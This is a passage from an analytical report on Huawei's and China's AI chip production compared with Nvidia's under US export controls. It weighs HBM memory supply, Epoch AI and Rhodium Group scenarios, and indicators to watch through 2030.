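Memory would still be the binding constraint in 2028, because another gigabyte of HBM would let Huawei finish more chips. But on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, HBM's share of the gap falls from about four fifths in 2026 to just over half in 2028, so the two problems would be about equally important by then.

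Huawei's schedule could change the 2028 figures. Epoch AI treats the 960 as Huawei's main chip that year. If Huawei launched the 970 in early 2028 and used all its HBM for that chip, the same memory would support nearly 2 million H100e, or about 2% of Nvidia's output. Rubin Ultra's memory is also uncertain, since Nvidia has reportedly considered cutting it from about 1,000 gigabytes to as little as 192 because HBM is scarce for everyone.

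The baseline leaves out smuggled memory. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes itself in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. It estimates that this would cost over $40 billion, assuming $15 a gigabyte. At the Shenzhen broker's prices cited earlier, the same memory would cost around $300–450 billion. Smuggling on that scale is not realistic, but a smaller amount could double Huawei's output.

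### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under two possible American policies. In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers. In the enforcement scenario, it blocks renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

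| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Robust enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

The effect of enforcing American export controls depends heavily on how fast Chinese chip production grows. Enforcement makes the 2030 gap more than three times as large if production grows slowly, but less than twice as large if it grows fast.

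These figures also bear on Jensen Huang's argument that the controls strengthen China's chip industry. If enforcement caused China's production to grow fast and a transactional policy caused it to grow slowly, the 2030 gap would be fivefold under either policy. Enforcement would still have given the United States a much larger lead in 2027, which matters most if the decisive period is short, as Anthropic believes. If China's production would grow at the same rate under either policy, enforcement leaves a larger gap throughout.

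Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between the two policies is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influences in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.

These ratios are much smaller than Epoch AI's because they count different things. The effect is already visible in figures given earlier:

| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's 2026 output to Huawei's output with Chinese HBM | 190 |
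| Nvidia's 2026 output to Huawei's whole output | 26 |
| Nvidia's 2026 output to that of all Chinese chipmakers | 21 |
| Computing power in the United States to that available to Chinese firms, end of 2025 | About 5 |

The last row assumes that 70% of the world's 20 million H100e was in the United States and uses ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for China. About two thirds of China's total came from foreign chips, which Huawei's output figures leave out. Nvidia also sells worldwide, so its output is larger than the computing power the United States adds.

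Even Rhodium Group's measure doesn't compare the computing power that the two countries' companies can use. It leaves out American companies' data centres abroad, and it seems to count chips in the United States for both countries if Chinese firms rent them. Rented chips are also a less reliable supply than owned ones, because Washington could cut off access. In the transactional scenario, a threefold gap in 2030 would depend partly on American permission.

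The fast-growth case seems more optimistic about China than Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. If Nvidia makes 23 million H100e in 2026, 48 million in 2027 and 100 million a year from 2028 to 2030, and 70% stays in the United States, the country would add about 260 million H100e by the end of 2030. China would then need about 52 million for the gap to be fivefold.

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei would make roughly 17 to 23 million from 2028 to 2030 if its output grew at a steady rate. If Huawei accounted for 65% of Chinese production, the national total would be 25 to 36 million. The gap would be 7 to 10 times, even if Nvidia's output stopped growing after 2028. Rhodium Group may expect faster growth in China, or slower growth in the United States, where electricity supply could delay new data centres.

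### Why China could rise faster

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm IDC, cited by 华尔街见闻, later counted about 812,000 from Huawei alone. McGuire had used 800,000 as an aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. But Huawei made many of those chips with stockpiled foreign memory and TSMC dies, so the error reflects how well China prepared for the controls more than how much its factories can produce.

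A surprise is most likely in memory. China already makes DRAM on a large scale, and other companies, such as JHICC and Swaysure, could join CXMT and XMC in making HBM. Huawei is also designing its own HBM with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as the current industry standard, HBM4, according to すまほん!!. Using more lines can compensate for a lower speed per line. If the 970 has eight stacks, each must supply 1,800 gigabytes a second. With 4,096 lines, each line would carry about 3.5 gigabits a second, instead of 7 with the standard design.

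Huawei's design bonds five whole wafers together. This takes fewer steps than stacking dies one at a time, but bad dies can't be removed before bonding. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, 59% of the stacks would have five good layers.

China is well placed to use hybrid bonding. Chinese companies have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers this way. The export controls do not cover most of the bonding, alignment and polishing tools. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

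Developers could also reduce how much memory bandwidth their models need. Epoch AI notes that this would help Nvidia too, but it might help Huawei more. Huawei could then use more of the ordinary memory that China makes in large quantities, whereas Nvidia can already get most of the world's HBM.

Logic capacity could also grow faster than expected. Huawei is building its own factories, and Patel and colleagues note that export controls don't cover all of them. A Chinese lithography machine that used extreme ultraviolet light would help even more, because SMIC could print fine patterns in fewer exposures. But a prototype in 2028 would probably add little to output by 2030, because a factory needs many such machines, all running reliably for months.

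### Why China could rise more slowly

The stockpile of foreign HBM is nearly gone. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei's chips with HBM provide about 500,000 H100e in 2026, and three quarters of that depends on foreign memory. For 2027, the earlier wafer calculation gives about 385,000 CXMT wafers, almost four times the 2026 figure. If yields don't change, those wafers would supply enough memory for roughly 440,000 H100e of 96-gigabyte 950DTs or 290,000 H100e of 960DTs.

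Without foreign memory or better yields, Huawei's output of chips with HBM could stay flat or fall next year. That fits The Information's report that the 960DT will mostly use Korean memory. The chip needs as much memory as a B300 and more bandwidth, and CXMT has only just begun to make HBM3E. If Washington reduced smuggling, Huawei might launch the 960DT on time but ship very few.

McGuire is more pessimistic than Epoch AI about Huawei's share. He expected it to fall to 1% of Nvidia's output in 2027, or 2% if Huawei made 4 million chips. He assumed that all of those chips would be 950s, so the new schedule makes his figures somewhat too low. But he is still right that Huawei has to increase its chip production very quickly just to offset Nvidia's faster improvement per chip.

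Demand could also outgrow supply. McGuire says the computing power used to train the largest models has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would grow about 2.9 times a year between 2026 and 2028. If both rates continued, Huawei would make more chips each year, but those chips would support fewer of the largest training runs.

LogicFolding could be late as well. The tools for two-layer stacks are largely available. Stacks of three or more layers need vertical channels, and export controls cover some of the equipment for making and filling them. The MATCH Act could extend the restrictions if it passed and allied governments cooperated.

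Slower growth seems more likely until about 2028, because factories that will make chips by then need tools and trained staff soon. After that, the range of possible outcomes is much wider. By 2030, China could have several large HBM producers, or it could still be struggling to turn its DRAM into reliable stacks.

### Dates to watch

| Date | Event | Sign of a faster rise | Sign of a slower rise |
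|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Huawei presents its HBM design | Results from stacks ready for mass production | Results from a test chip only |
| First quarter of 2027 | 960DT launch | Large deliveries with Chinese memory | Few chips, or mostly Korean memory |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 960PR and first 960 SuperPoD | Cheap memory and high volume | Memory that competes with the 960DT's |
| End of 2027 | CXMT's HBM production | Over 55,000 wafers a month | Still near 30,000 |
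| 2028 | 970 launch | Early in the year, at the promised speed | At the end of the year, or with lower specifications |
| End of 2028 | CXMT's HBM production | Over 100,000 wafers a month | Well below that |
| 2029 | 980 launch | Speed doubles again without folding | A much smaller gain |
| 2030 | 990 launch | Folded chips in volume | Folding still limited to phones |
| End of 2030 | China's total HBM production | Near 600,000 wafers a month | Under 300,000 |

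Launch dates are the easiest of these signs to observe and probably the least informative, because Huawei can launch a chip on time and ship only a few thousand. Estimating memory supply from CXMT's wafer numbers also requires a yield figure. If half of its stacks failed, 100,000 wafers a month would supply only as much memory as 50,000 with no failures.

Taking apart a 970 in 2028 would show how many logic dies it has and how large they are, and therefore how much of the gain came from packaging. The dies' transistor density would show whether N+4 was in use, and the markings on the memory would show who made it. A 970 with seven small dies and Chinese HBM, sold in the hundreds of thousands, would be good evidence that China could approach Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030.
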